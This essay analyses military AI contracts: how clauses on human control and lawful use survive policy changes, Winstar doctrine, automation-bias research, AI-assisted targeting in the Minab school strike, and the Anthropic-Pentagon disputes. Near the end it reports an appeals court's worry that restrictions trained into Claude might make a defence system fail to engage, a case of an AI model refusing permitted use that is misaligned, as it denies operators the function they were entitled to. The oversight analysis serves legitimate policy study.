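Under the moving reference, the vendor benefits if the rules are tightened, but the department can also loosen the contract without asking the vendor. The fixed-date reference prevents that but is less convenient, because operators would have to follow both the current directive and the old one. The old directive's exemptions would also apply, and it requires approval from officials whose posts might no longer exist.

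### OpenAI's claim and its published wording

OpenAI wrote in the Q&A it published with its agreement that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Use of its models would therefore have to meet those standards even if the government later changed them. A user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the department acts. Katrina Mulligan replied that OpenAI had intended the law at signing.

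The published wording does not obviously preserve the human-control guarantee if the law changes. It gives no date for "applicable law", and the weapons sentence applies only where some other rule requires human control, also without a date. The contract does cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, but in the next sentence, which is about testing. The department could therefore keep every testing rule from 2023 and still stop requiring human judgment.

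The surveillance clause also contains years, but they are part of the names of the statutes it lists, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended both acts many times, and presumably neither party meant to adopt surveillance law as it stood in 1978.

### The analysis by Howard and Versweyveld

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, published on 2 March, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded that OpenAI had misread its own contract. Brad Carson commented on a draft.

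They begin with the permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which they think the rest of that sentence hardly narrows. They then discuss the weapons ban, which depends on another rule and would disappear with it. They read the testing sentence as a description of the 2023 directive rather than a promise to follow it, because nothing in the wording makes the directive part of the contract.

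They then argue that American courts judge a contract's lawfulness by the law in force when a party performs it, not when the party signs it. Their main example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). A railway had settled an injury claim in 1871 by giving a couple free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise, although it had been valid when the railway made it.

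Those who think later law would govern such a clause also argue that the government, as a party to the contract, cannot sign away its power to legislate. They cite *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state's ban on lotteries even though the state had earlier granted a company a lottery charter. They rely most on the Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a dispute about savings banks. By their account, those banks' contracts also required compliance with "all applicable statutes", and the Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later.

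Howard and Versweyveld also point out that a contract can include a "freezing clause", which states that only the law at the date of signing will govern. These clauses, found mainly in international investment agreements, would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. OpenAI's excerpt does not contain one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that one would be enforceable against the government anyway.

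### The best reply

A lawyer for OpenAI could concede much of this reading and still contest the claim that a contract cannot fix a standard.

*Mottley* concerned a promise that a later law made illegal to keep. A promise to keep people involved in the use of force would become illegal to keep only if Congress ordered the department to leave them out. If the department drops its own standard, it can still do what it promised. The promise also doesn't stop Congress from legislating. It limits what one customer does with one product, whereas the lottery company in *Stone* wanted to keep a state from regulating its business.

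The savings banks won in *Winstar*, so the case helps OpenAI more than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. They quote Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that governments "do not ordinarily agree to curtail their sovereign or legislative powers" as a sign that courts would presume a freezing clause invalid. But Scalia was describing a presumption about what governments intend when they sign contracts, and he found that the banks had overcome it.

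Fixed-date references are also more common than the comparison with investment agreements implies. Ordinary federal contracts adopt procurement clauses by number and date, and a later edition does not normally alter a signed contract. It seems the department could adopt the 2023 directive in the same way.

On the published wording, though, OpenAI's reply supports only part of its claim. Courts try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and they tend to let a specific term prevail over a general one. A judge might therefore hold the department to the 2023 testing rules, since the sentence says AI "must undergo" the testing and gives the directive's date. *All Lawful Use* is more doubtful, and predicts that if the policy changed, the dated sentence would at best conflict with the undated permission.

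Neither principle extends the date to the sentence on human control. OpenAI could argue that "well-established" oversight protocols means those already established at signing, including the 2023 directive. That reading is possible, but one adjective is weak support for it. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would carry more weight if the department had said it intended the same thing.

Howard and Versweyveld are therefore probably right about this contract, though they overstate how hard it would be to write a better one. They acknowledge that the unpublished text could contain a freezing clause, but OpenAI would be unlikely to leave unpublished the wording that best supported its claim. The parties could settle this by adding one sentence: "In this agreement, 'Department policy' means DoD Directive 3000.09 as in force on 25 January 2023, whatever changes the department later makes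 to it."

### If the department drops the human-judgment standard

Suppose the department replaces Directive 3000.09 next year. The new version keeps the testing rules but omits the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", along with the related limits on time and area. Congress passes no new law. The air force then plans two missions with a model that runs in the cloud, and its lawyers conclude that both comply with the law of armed conflict.

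In the bounded mission, a commander tells the model to search ten kilometres of road for two hours and destroy enemy fuel trucks. The model picks the trucks and orders drones to hit them. In the open-ended mission, the model also decides where to search, what kinds of target to attack and when to stop, and nobody reviews its decisions.

| Contract wording | Bounded mission | Open-ended mission |
|---|---|---|
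| Moving reference to the directive | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fixed-date reference to the 2023 directive | Permitted if the system passes the 2023 tests and reviews | Barred |
| OpenAI's published wording, on its natural reading | Permitted, perhaps subject to the 2023 testing rules | Permitted, perhaps subject to the 2023 testing rules |
| Specific guarantee that a person approves each target | Barred | Barred |

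The moving reference gives the vendor nothing to object to, because the department has changed the policy that the contract follows.

The fixed-date reference preserves the 2023 standard, including its flexibility. The bounded mission can meet that standard because the commander exercised judgment before launch by choosing the road, the period and the kind of target. The open-ended mission fails it because the system does not keep its attacks within limits that a commander intended. Fixing the date would not help a vendor that wants a person to approve each strike, because the 2023 directive never required such approval.

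OpenAI's wording has the same effect as a clause that follows the law as it changes, except perhaps on testing. Once no policy requires human control, the condition in the weapons sentence no longer applies. If a court accepted OpenAI's view that the contract locks in today's policy, the company would still have to show that today's policy requires "human control". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes that difficult, because it distinguishes the human judgment the directive requires from manual control of the weapon.

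The specific guarantee applies in the same way before and after the change because it does not mention the directive. It also rules out the bounded mission, which the department may consider sensible. Whether that makes the guarantee too restrictive depends on what human control should require, and tying the contract to the version of a policy in force on a set date cannot settle that.

The department could also keep the standard but loosen the directive's definitions. Just Security notes that the directive leaves unclear how narrow a "specific target group" must be. If a new glossary let "any armoured vehicle in this valley" count as one group, some weapons that now count as autonomous would become semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. A clause that cites the directive as of a fixed date would keep the old glossary, including its vagueness.

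An agency can also keep its rules but let an official waive them. The Department of Homeland Security did this with its AI directive, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and governmentwide policy. A vendor whose contract said only that the agency would follow its AI directive would now be relying partly on that officer's discretion.

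Nothing public shows that the Department of War plans to delete the human-judgment standard. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the pending update, requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning people can monitor what they do and take corrective action as needed. A directive consistent with that requirement would presumably keep some human role.

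In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, said he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But Bloomberg reported that the department's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains a warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A multi-year contract could easily still be in force if the department decides it must adopt such systems.

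### Winstar and the government's promises

The government both makes contracts and makes law, so it sometimes passes a law that interferes with a promise it has already made. *Winstar* is the leading modern case on who bears the resulting loss.

In the 1980s hundreds of American savings banks, known as thrifts, became insolvent. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay out, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts to take over failing ones. The main inducement was an accounting concession. If a failing thrift owed $100 million and had assets worth $80 million, the buyer could record the $20 million gap as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the capital reserves that regulators required.

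In 1989 Congress barred thrifts from counting this goodwill. Three thrifts that had made such deals sued. Regulators had seized two of them for failing to meet the new requirements, and the third had avoided seizure by raising private money. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the thrifts. The new statute applied to the thrifts, so regulators could no longer honour the deals, but the government had to pay damages for breaking them.

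The government had raised two defences that could also come up in a dispute over military AI.

Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to change regulations, unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. Four justices, led by David Souter, held that the doctrine did not apply because the thrifts were enforcing a promise that the government would cover the cost if the law changed, not seeking an exemption from the new law. Paying that cost left Congress as free to legislate as before. Scalia and two others thought the doctrine did apply, because almost any contract could be described as a promise to pay if something goes wrong, but they found the promise clear enough to satisfy it.

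The seven justices therefore agreed on the result but not on why the defence failed. The department could still argue that a limit on how the armed forces fight surrenders sovereign power. On Souter's approach, a vendor that asked only for money would have a good answer to that argument, while one that asked a judge to halt a weapon would have a weaker one. On Scalia's approach, the vendor would need very clear wording, such as "The department will not attack a target unless a person has approved it". OpenAI says its reference to applicable law means the law as it stood on a particular date, but the clause gives no date, so its wording is not clear.

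Under the **sovereign acts doctrine**, the government is not automatically liable as a contractor for actions it takes for the public generally. If Congress closed a port to all shipping during a war, a company that had agreed to deliver goods to a navy base there could not treat the closure as a breach by the navy. The doctrine is meant to put the government in the same position as a private customer, who would not be liable for a law that someone else had passed.

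Souter and two other justices would not have applied this defence in *Winstar*, because a substantial effect of the 1989 act was to release the government from its own bad bargains. Four justices added that even a general law would not have been enough. The government would also have had to show that the parties assumed the law would not change and that nothing in the contract made the government bear that risk. It could show neither, since everyone knew that banking rules changed often and the promises covered what would happen when they did.

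That reasoning would help a vendor whose contract refers to the directive as it stood on a fixed date. The department had already revised Directive 3000.09 before OpenAI signed, and for any contract signed after 5 June 2026 it would be under a presidential order to revise it again, so it could hardly claim that a new version was unforeseen. A clause that began "even if the department later amends" would also show that the department was meant to bear the risk of a change.

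### Why a directive is different from a statute

How much these doctrines matter depends on what kind of change has taken place.

A new statutory ban is the simplest case, since a legal-compliance clause then becomes more restrictive without any negotiation.

The hardest case would be a statute that required the department to do what the contract forbids. Congress might require every navy ship to carry an interceptor that fires without human approval. If the department could comply only by using the vendor's model, it would have to break its promise. It could then raise both *Winstar* defences, and the outcome would depend largely on the wording of the contract.

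A new statute is far more likely to merely allow more than the old law did. That creates no conflict, because the department can follow the statute and keep its promise. Neither doctrine should excuse a breach that no law required.

A revised directive is also one of these permissive changes. Even if it required the air force to remove people from every decision to strike, the leaders who issued it could make an exception for a model that the department had agreed to use differently. A private company cannot escape a contract by instructing its staff in a memo to ignore it, and the sovereign acts doctrine is supposed to put the government in no better position.

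The department could still argue that revising the directive was a sovereign act. Courts have treated some executive and military decisions that way, and Howard and Versweyveld cite an appeals court that called the sovereign acts doctrine "inherent in every government contract". If the department revised the directive during a war, for reasons unrelated to any vendor, its lawyers could present the revision as an act of general public importance. But they would need to explain why the department could not have kept its promise.

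A directive also gives weaker protection than a statute, because a vendor generally cannot sue the department for breaking its own internal policy. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A vendor would normally need its contract to make such a policy an enforceable promise, so it matters whether OpenAI's contract adopts the directive or only mentions it.

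Congress requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09 and to explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service. This rule does not require notice to vendors, so if the department kept a revision secret, a company whose contract follows the current version of the directive might not learn that the contract's meaning had changed.

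### Who wants the amendment

Even a perfectly drafted fixed-date clause lasts only until the parties agree to change it. OpenAI and the department announced stricter surveillance wording two days after the company published the original, and they could loosen it just as quickly. OpenAI says that serving the department's intelligence agencies would require a new agreement, but that requirement is an obstacle only if OpenAI is willing to refuse one.

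The Anthropic dispute also began with a request to change existing terms, and when Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. *All Lawful Use* asked what would prevent the department from putting the same pressure on OpenAI. Contract wording cannot prevent that pressure, and determines only which side has to ask for a change and what can lawfully follow a refusal.

NSPM-11 has since given the department more leverage over vendors. One of its policies is that no company should have "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that a mission depends on, and a vendor that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies risks losing its contracts.

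A written promise by the department does not give a vendor any such capability, but a filter the vendor controls might. Read literally, the memorandum therefore threatens OpenAI's technical safeguards more than it threatens a specific written guarantee. Officials may read it less literally when a vendor refuses an amendment, and they can end a contract "for convenience" without showing that the vendor did anything wrong.

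A vendor's ability to refuse an amendment depends on how much the department needs its model and how much the vendor needs the money. The department now has several suppliers, so each has less power to keep an old clause. The parties could agree that no amendment loosening a human-control guarantee takes effect until the defence committees have had it for 30 days, but they could later delete that requirement too, unless Congress had put it in a statute.

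## What a promise of human control has to specify

A contract that promises "human control" without relying on any law or policy avoids the problem that laws and policies can later change. But the parties can still disagree about what they promised, because the phrase can describe at least three arrangements.

### Three forms of human control

Under strike-by-strike approval, a person approves each target before the system attacks it. Under supervision, the system chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under advance approval, a person decides beforehand what kind of target the system may attack, where and for how long, and the system works within those limits.

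The anti-drone gun from the opening example could be under any of three kinds of human control. With strike-by-strike approval, an operator presses a button for every drone. With supervision, the gun fires by itself, and the operator can stop it with a switch. With advance approval, the base commander allows the gun to shoot down any drone that crosses the fence between midnight and dawn, and nobody has to watch.

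Public bodies have used the language of control for approval of each target, supervision, and advance approval within limits. The European Defence Fund's "meaningful human control" over attacks on people most naturally means that a person approves each target. NSPM-11's requirement that AI systems be "controllable" describes supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts both supervision and limits on target type, area and duration as means of human control. Those limits are of the kind a commander sets when giving advance approval.

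If a contract says only "human control", the vendor may expect an officer to approve every strike while the department plans to approve an area once.

The clause also has to specify the conditions under which the person decides, not just the form of control. An officer who spends a day studying a road before approving a two-hour mission may know more about what the drones will hit than an operator who looks at each target for two seconds.

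### Approval without control

A person who formally approves a strike adds little control if they accept whatever the software proposes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, includes both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no warning.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about military personnel. Horowitz is the former official who worked on the 2023 directive. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

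Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an identification that was sometimes wrong. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%).

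They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate how often people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 44% of them with AI advice, which would produce about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and they analysed 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and someone who keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed is not rejecting its advice.

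The low rate of automation bias is encouraging for the department, but the test differed from real targeting. Cadets identified each aircraft before they saw the AI's answer, whereas an officer working through a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the software gives no warning. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%), although that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who receives an inflated account of a system's testing might trust the system too much.

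Research outside the military also suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers who had little reason to check the advice, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore check a more reliable model less carefully.

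People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a crew instead trusted a machine that was wrong. An American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. People decided to fire in both cases, so a clause requiring only a person's approval would not have prevented either.

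In Gaza, Israel's forces used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to early reports, reviewers had only seconds for each target, which raised the question of how long a reviewer needs. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. They say this in a footnote that cites a single newspaper article, so it does not settle the matter. Even if they are right, someone decided how high the system's confidence had to be before it recommended a person as a target, and a clause about final approval would not cover that decision.

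### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon's internal investigation is the closest thing to an official American finding on AI-assisted targeting in 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to delay its release until after the elections, and it appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

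The public account comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show the school walled off by 2017, with a football pitch and play markings visible in 2018. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes to the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

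Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in past conflicts.

According to the officials, some people at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If so, some Centcom staff expected warnings that nobody had promised, which is the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment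 could not measure.

No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. American doctrine treats "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, as optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that it was unclear whether Centcom had done it.

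Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. That may well be true, since nothing public shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The false database entry could have misled a slower process too. But if the people who approved the target thought it was a military facility, their approval did not protect the children inside.

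UN investigators were harsher in September, finding that the American failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", as reported in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding concerns the duty to verify targets, which applies whether or not an armed force uses AI.

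### Systems that recommend targets

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have affected the Minab strike, because people apparently chose the target and ordered the attack. Software that recommends targets without firing is called a decision-support system. Dorsey and colleagues had warned the same week that these systems were "understudied, under-addressed and unregulated".

Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder. Claude did not necessarily suggest the school, but its role shows how much targeting work a model can do without coming under Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons.

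A system that only makes recommendations can still shape the decision. A reviewer can reject any target on the list but cannot see what the software left out, such as a playground missing from its summary of an intelligence file. The software's ranking affects which targets reviewers consider first, and the number of proposals affects how long they can spend on each. If software sends 300 targets to one officer during an eight-hour shift, the officer has at most 96 seconds for each.

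The department would lose a great deal if a contract banned these recommendations altogether. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

Software can also catch mistakes. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. A contract could let the department use recommendations from such software but set conditions on what a person does with them.

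### Redrafting a vague clause

The unnamed company's agreement described by the Associated Press is a useful starting point. A clause that matched the description might read:

> There should be human oversight of any mission in which the AI system acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

For attacks on buildings and other fixed sites, a vendor that wants strike-by-strike approval could propose this instead:

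> (1) If the department uses the model to find, identify, rank or recommend a fixed site as a target, or to direct a weapon at one, it will not attack that site until a person has approved it individually. (2) That person will be the commander responsible for the attack or an officer the commander has named in writing. (3) Before the decision, the department will show that person the evidence that the site is a military objective, the date of each piece of evidence, any contrary information it has found, and a list of what the software does not check. (4) The department will set a minimum review time for each type of site and will not assign anyone more sites than they can review in that time. (5) The person may reject any site. After approval, someone with authority to cancel the attack will remain available while the weapon can still be stopped or diverted. (6) The department will record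 the model's output, the material shown, the time spent, the decision and the name of the person who made it, and keep the record for five years.

The clause's old wording applies only if the system "acts" with some autonomy, and the department could argue that a model that proposes targets to an officer does not. The new wording applies whenever the model helps choose the target. It includes "find" and "identify" because a model can leave a site off a list or mislabel it without recommending anything. It would not cover a model that only forecasts the weather for the mission. The redraft also replaces "should" with "will" to make the duty binding.

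A promise of human control has to specify who decides. A technician who checks that the software is running could count as "human oversight". The new clause requires a person who has the authority to refuse the strike and whom investigators can later identify.

**What the person must know.** If evidence had to show its date, the reviewer at Minab might have seen that the information was years old. The required list of what the software does not check is meant to prevent the misunderstanding some Centcom staff had about Maven. Neither requirement would guarantee a correct decision. The department might still not have found the analyst's 2019 note, because it was in an unconnected system.

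**How long the person has.** Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Limiting reviewers' workload at least gives them time to read each file, though a minimum review time cannot ensure that they do. At ten minutes each, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours to review, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That seems manageable for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, especially as staff can review many fixed sites before a war begins.

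A promise of human control has to specify whether anyone can cancel an attack after it is approved, because new information may arrive, such as a report of civilians sheltering in the target building. If a weapon can be called back, the clause requires someone to be available to do it. The clause does not require every weapon to have this capability, because some cannot be called back.

A promise of human control has to specify what record the department keeps. After a mistaken strike, that record would help investigators tell whether a reviewer ignored a photograph of a playground or never saw it.

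The redraft sets out a precise procedure, but whether a building is a military objective remains a matter of judgment, so the department could follow every step and still attack a school.

### The case for a flexible standard

The department can reasonably object that no single procedure suits every weapon. Officers can study a building for days before they attack it, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A rule requiring lengthy study would leave the ship exposed, while one permitting split-second decisions would allow careless attacks on buildings. The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment lets officials ask for more human involvement in attacking the building than in defending the ship. Dorsey and colleagues report that defence officials consider categorical limits unworkable because operations take place in grey zones.

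More human involvement does not always make an attack safer. The Vincennes crew would probably have killed nobody if they had accepted the ship's identification of the aircraft. For some weapons, a commander may make a better decision hours earlier, with a map and a lawyer, than an operator makes during the attack. Officers who must approve every shot may start doing so out of habit, and the department could then point to their signatures as proof of control. A detailed procedure can also become outdated as weapons and tactics change, while the word "appropriate" can be applied to new conditions without an amendment.

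These are good reasons to vary the form of control, but they do not require the contract to leave the form unstated. The parties could list the permitted form for each use in an annex:

| Use of the model | Form of control |
|---|---|
| Attack on a building or other fixed site | Strike-by-strike approval under the redrafted clause |
| Drones searching a stretch of road for enemy fuel trucks | Advance approval of the road, hours and type of truck, with live supervision |
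| Gun defending a base against drones | Supervision by an operator who can stop the gun at once |

A person would have to approve each target for any use the parties had not yet added to the list. Commanders would have different rules for different weapons, and the vendor would know those rules before signing.

The annex would still limit the department's freedom somewhat. The department would have to negotiate before using the model in a new kind of weapon with less than strike-by-strike approval, and the contract would need a separate rule for emergencies in which nobody has time to approve anything. If the contract said only "appropriate", the department could make that choice alone. That may satisfy a vendor that trusts the department's judgment, but a vendor needs the annex if it wants a say in how much control people keep.

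## Operational situations the clause did not anticipate

An annex that sets the form of human control for each weapon covers only the situations its drafters thought of. The department will eventually face an attack or mission the contract does not describe. Someone must then decide, perhaps within seconds, whether the department may use the model, and the contract's wording largely determines who makes that decision.

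### Rules and standards

"Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, while "do not drive faster than is safe" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers using a rule decide what people may do before anyone acts, but with a standard they leave much of that decision to the people who must follow it and to the judge who later reviews what they did.

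Kaplow argued that this timing affects who has to do the work. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards usually take more effort to follow and enforce, because each driver and each judge has to decide what "safe" means on a particular road. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

A rule can also give the wrong result. The speed limit forbids a parent from driving an injured child to hospital at 60 on an empty road, and it allows a driver to do 50 on ice. A standard handles both cases better, provided whoever applies it is honest and has good judgment.

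A ban on attacking any target that a person has not approved is a rule, while a promise of "appropriate human oversight" is a standard. A legal-compliance clause brings in rules and standards, because the law of armed conflict contains both flat prohibitions, such as the one on killing prisoners, and standards, such as proportionality.

Kaplow treated how detailed a provision is as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A ban with twenty written exceptions is more complicated than a ban with none, but it is still a rule if the parties settled the exceptions beforehand. A vendor that fears its ban will produce the wrong result during a missile attack can therefore write a more detailed rule instead of replacing the ban with a standard.

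An operator with 30 seconds to act in an emergency has no time to interpret a flexibly worded standard, although people often cite emergencies to defend such wording. The department would have to turn the standard into orders beforehand, and those orders would be rules that the vendor had no part in writing.

The department would also usually judge its own compliance, since courts seldom review a decision to fire. Anthropic's lawyers objected to "as appropriate" for much the same reason, and late in the talks the department was willing to drop most uses of the phrase, according to thezvi.

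### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and negotiating over remote possibilities may cost more than it is worth. The parties may also leave out a condition because no outsider could check whether it was met. For example, a judge without the radar data could not tell whether a threat had been "grave".

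When a situation arises that the contract did not anticipate, the important question is who has the right to decide. Under a legal-compliance clause, the department decides, subject to the law. Under a ban, the use is prohibited unless the vendor agrees to waive the ban, so the vendor has to decide even if it never wanted to.

Unanticipated situations help explain why the two sides described the same term so differently. Amodei called Anthropic's exceptions high-level categories that left operational decisions to the department. Hegseth told the company on 24 February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A ban is a fixed category as long as the parties accept what it rules out, but it starts to work like a veto when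 an emergency makes the department want something the ban forbids.

### The missile-attack exchange

In the best-known example, Emil Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop a missile attack on the United States. Accounts differ on the date, the weapon and Amodei's answer.

Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in the Semafor article *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer published a Washington Post account, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael then gave his own version in a declaration for Anthropic's lawsuit in California.

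| Source of the account | Date and threat | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December 2025; hypersonic missiles | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | "Last month", which would be January 2026; an intercontinental ballistic missile | "You could call us and we'd work it out" (the official's characterisation) |
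| Michael's declaration of 24 March 2026 | 4 December 2025; the passage quoted by the court mentions no weapon | The department would have to call "in real time" for an exception to a red line |
| Anthropic's spokesman, in Albergotti | No date given | The claim is "patently false"; every draft allowed "missile defense and similar uses" |

None of these accounts quotes Amodei directly, and Michael's declaration attributes the remark to "Anthropic leadership". Sources familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti that the company had offered an exception for missile defence. He also reported that Amodei repeated in the 24 February meeting that the department could use Claude to automate missile defence.

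Both sides could be partly right. Someone from Anthropic might have said on 4 December that the department should call about exceptions in general, and Michael might have applied this to his missile example. Anthropic might also have added missile defence to its drafts only after that meeting. The drafts that Michael and Amodei exchanged between December and March could confirm what the company offered in writing, but not what anyone said at the meeting.

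In his memorandum of 2 March, which the department used to justify the supply-chain risk designation, Michael went further and wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any restrictions on that chain beyond its usage policies. The judge described the phone call in Michael's account as an offer to permit an exception. That description is fair, but if a commander had to obtain the exception during an attack, the commander would in practice have needed Anthropic's approval to fire.

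Even then, the call would have been a request for permission, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The court found this undisputed. A commander who fired without calling would have breached the usage policy, but the lack of permission would not have stopped the model. The appeals court in Washington worried instead that restrictions trained into Claude might make a defence system "fail to engage".

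A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is a good objection to exceptions that someone else has to grant by phone, but a much weaker one to exceptions that commanders can invoke themselves. American rules of engagement, for instance, restrict when troops may fire but let them defend themselves without asking permission.

### The question about the January operation

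The other disputed case concerns the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had access to Claude through Palantir but that the model's exact role was unclear.

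The two sides disagree about a conversation after the raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a senior official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* gives a milder version, in which an Anthropic official discussed the operation during a regular check-in between the companies and the Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. The Palantir executive then alerted the Pentagon.

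Anthropic denied expressing concern. It also said it had "not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Department of War", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon may sever Anthropic relationship over AI safeguards*. That statement could be true even if an employee had asked Palantir about the raid.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation, but its account matches the press reports. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned, in a comment to a software vendor, the "propriety" of Claude's use. The court noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department, before it took action against Anthropic,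 that the company had no objection.

In his memorandum, Michael described the use as "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor, so he and Amodei seem to have agreed that the contract allowed it. But MeriTalk reported that the appeals court's majority cited a dispute over whether contractual restrictions barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority may have treated the executive's question as evidence of such a dispute, or may have had material that the California court did not.

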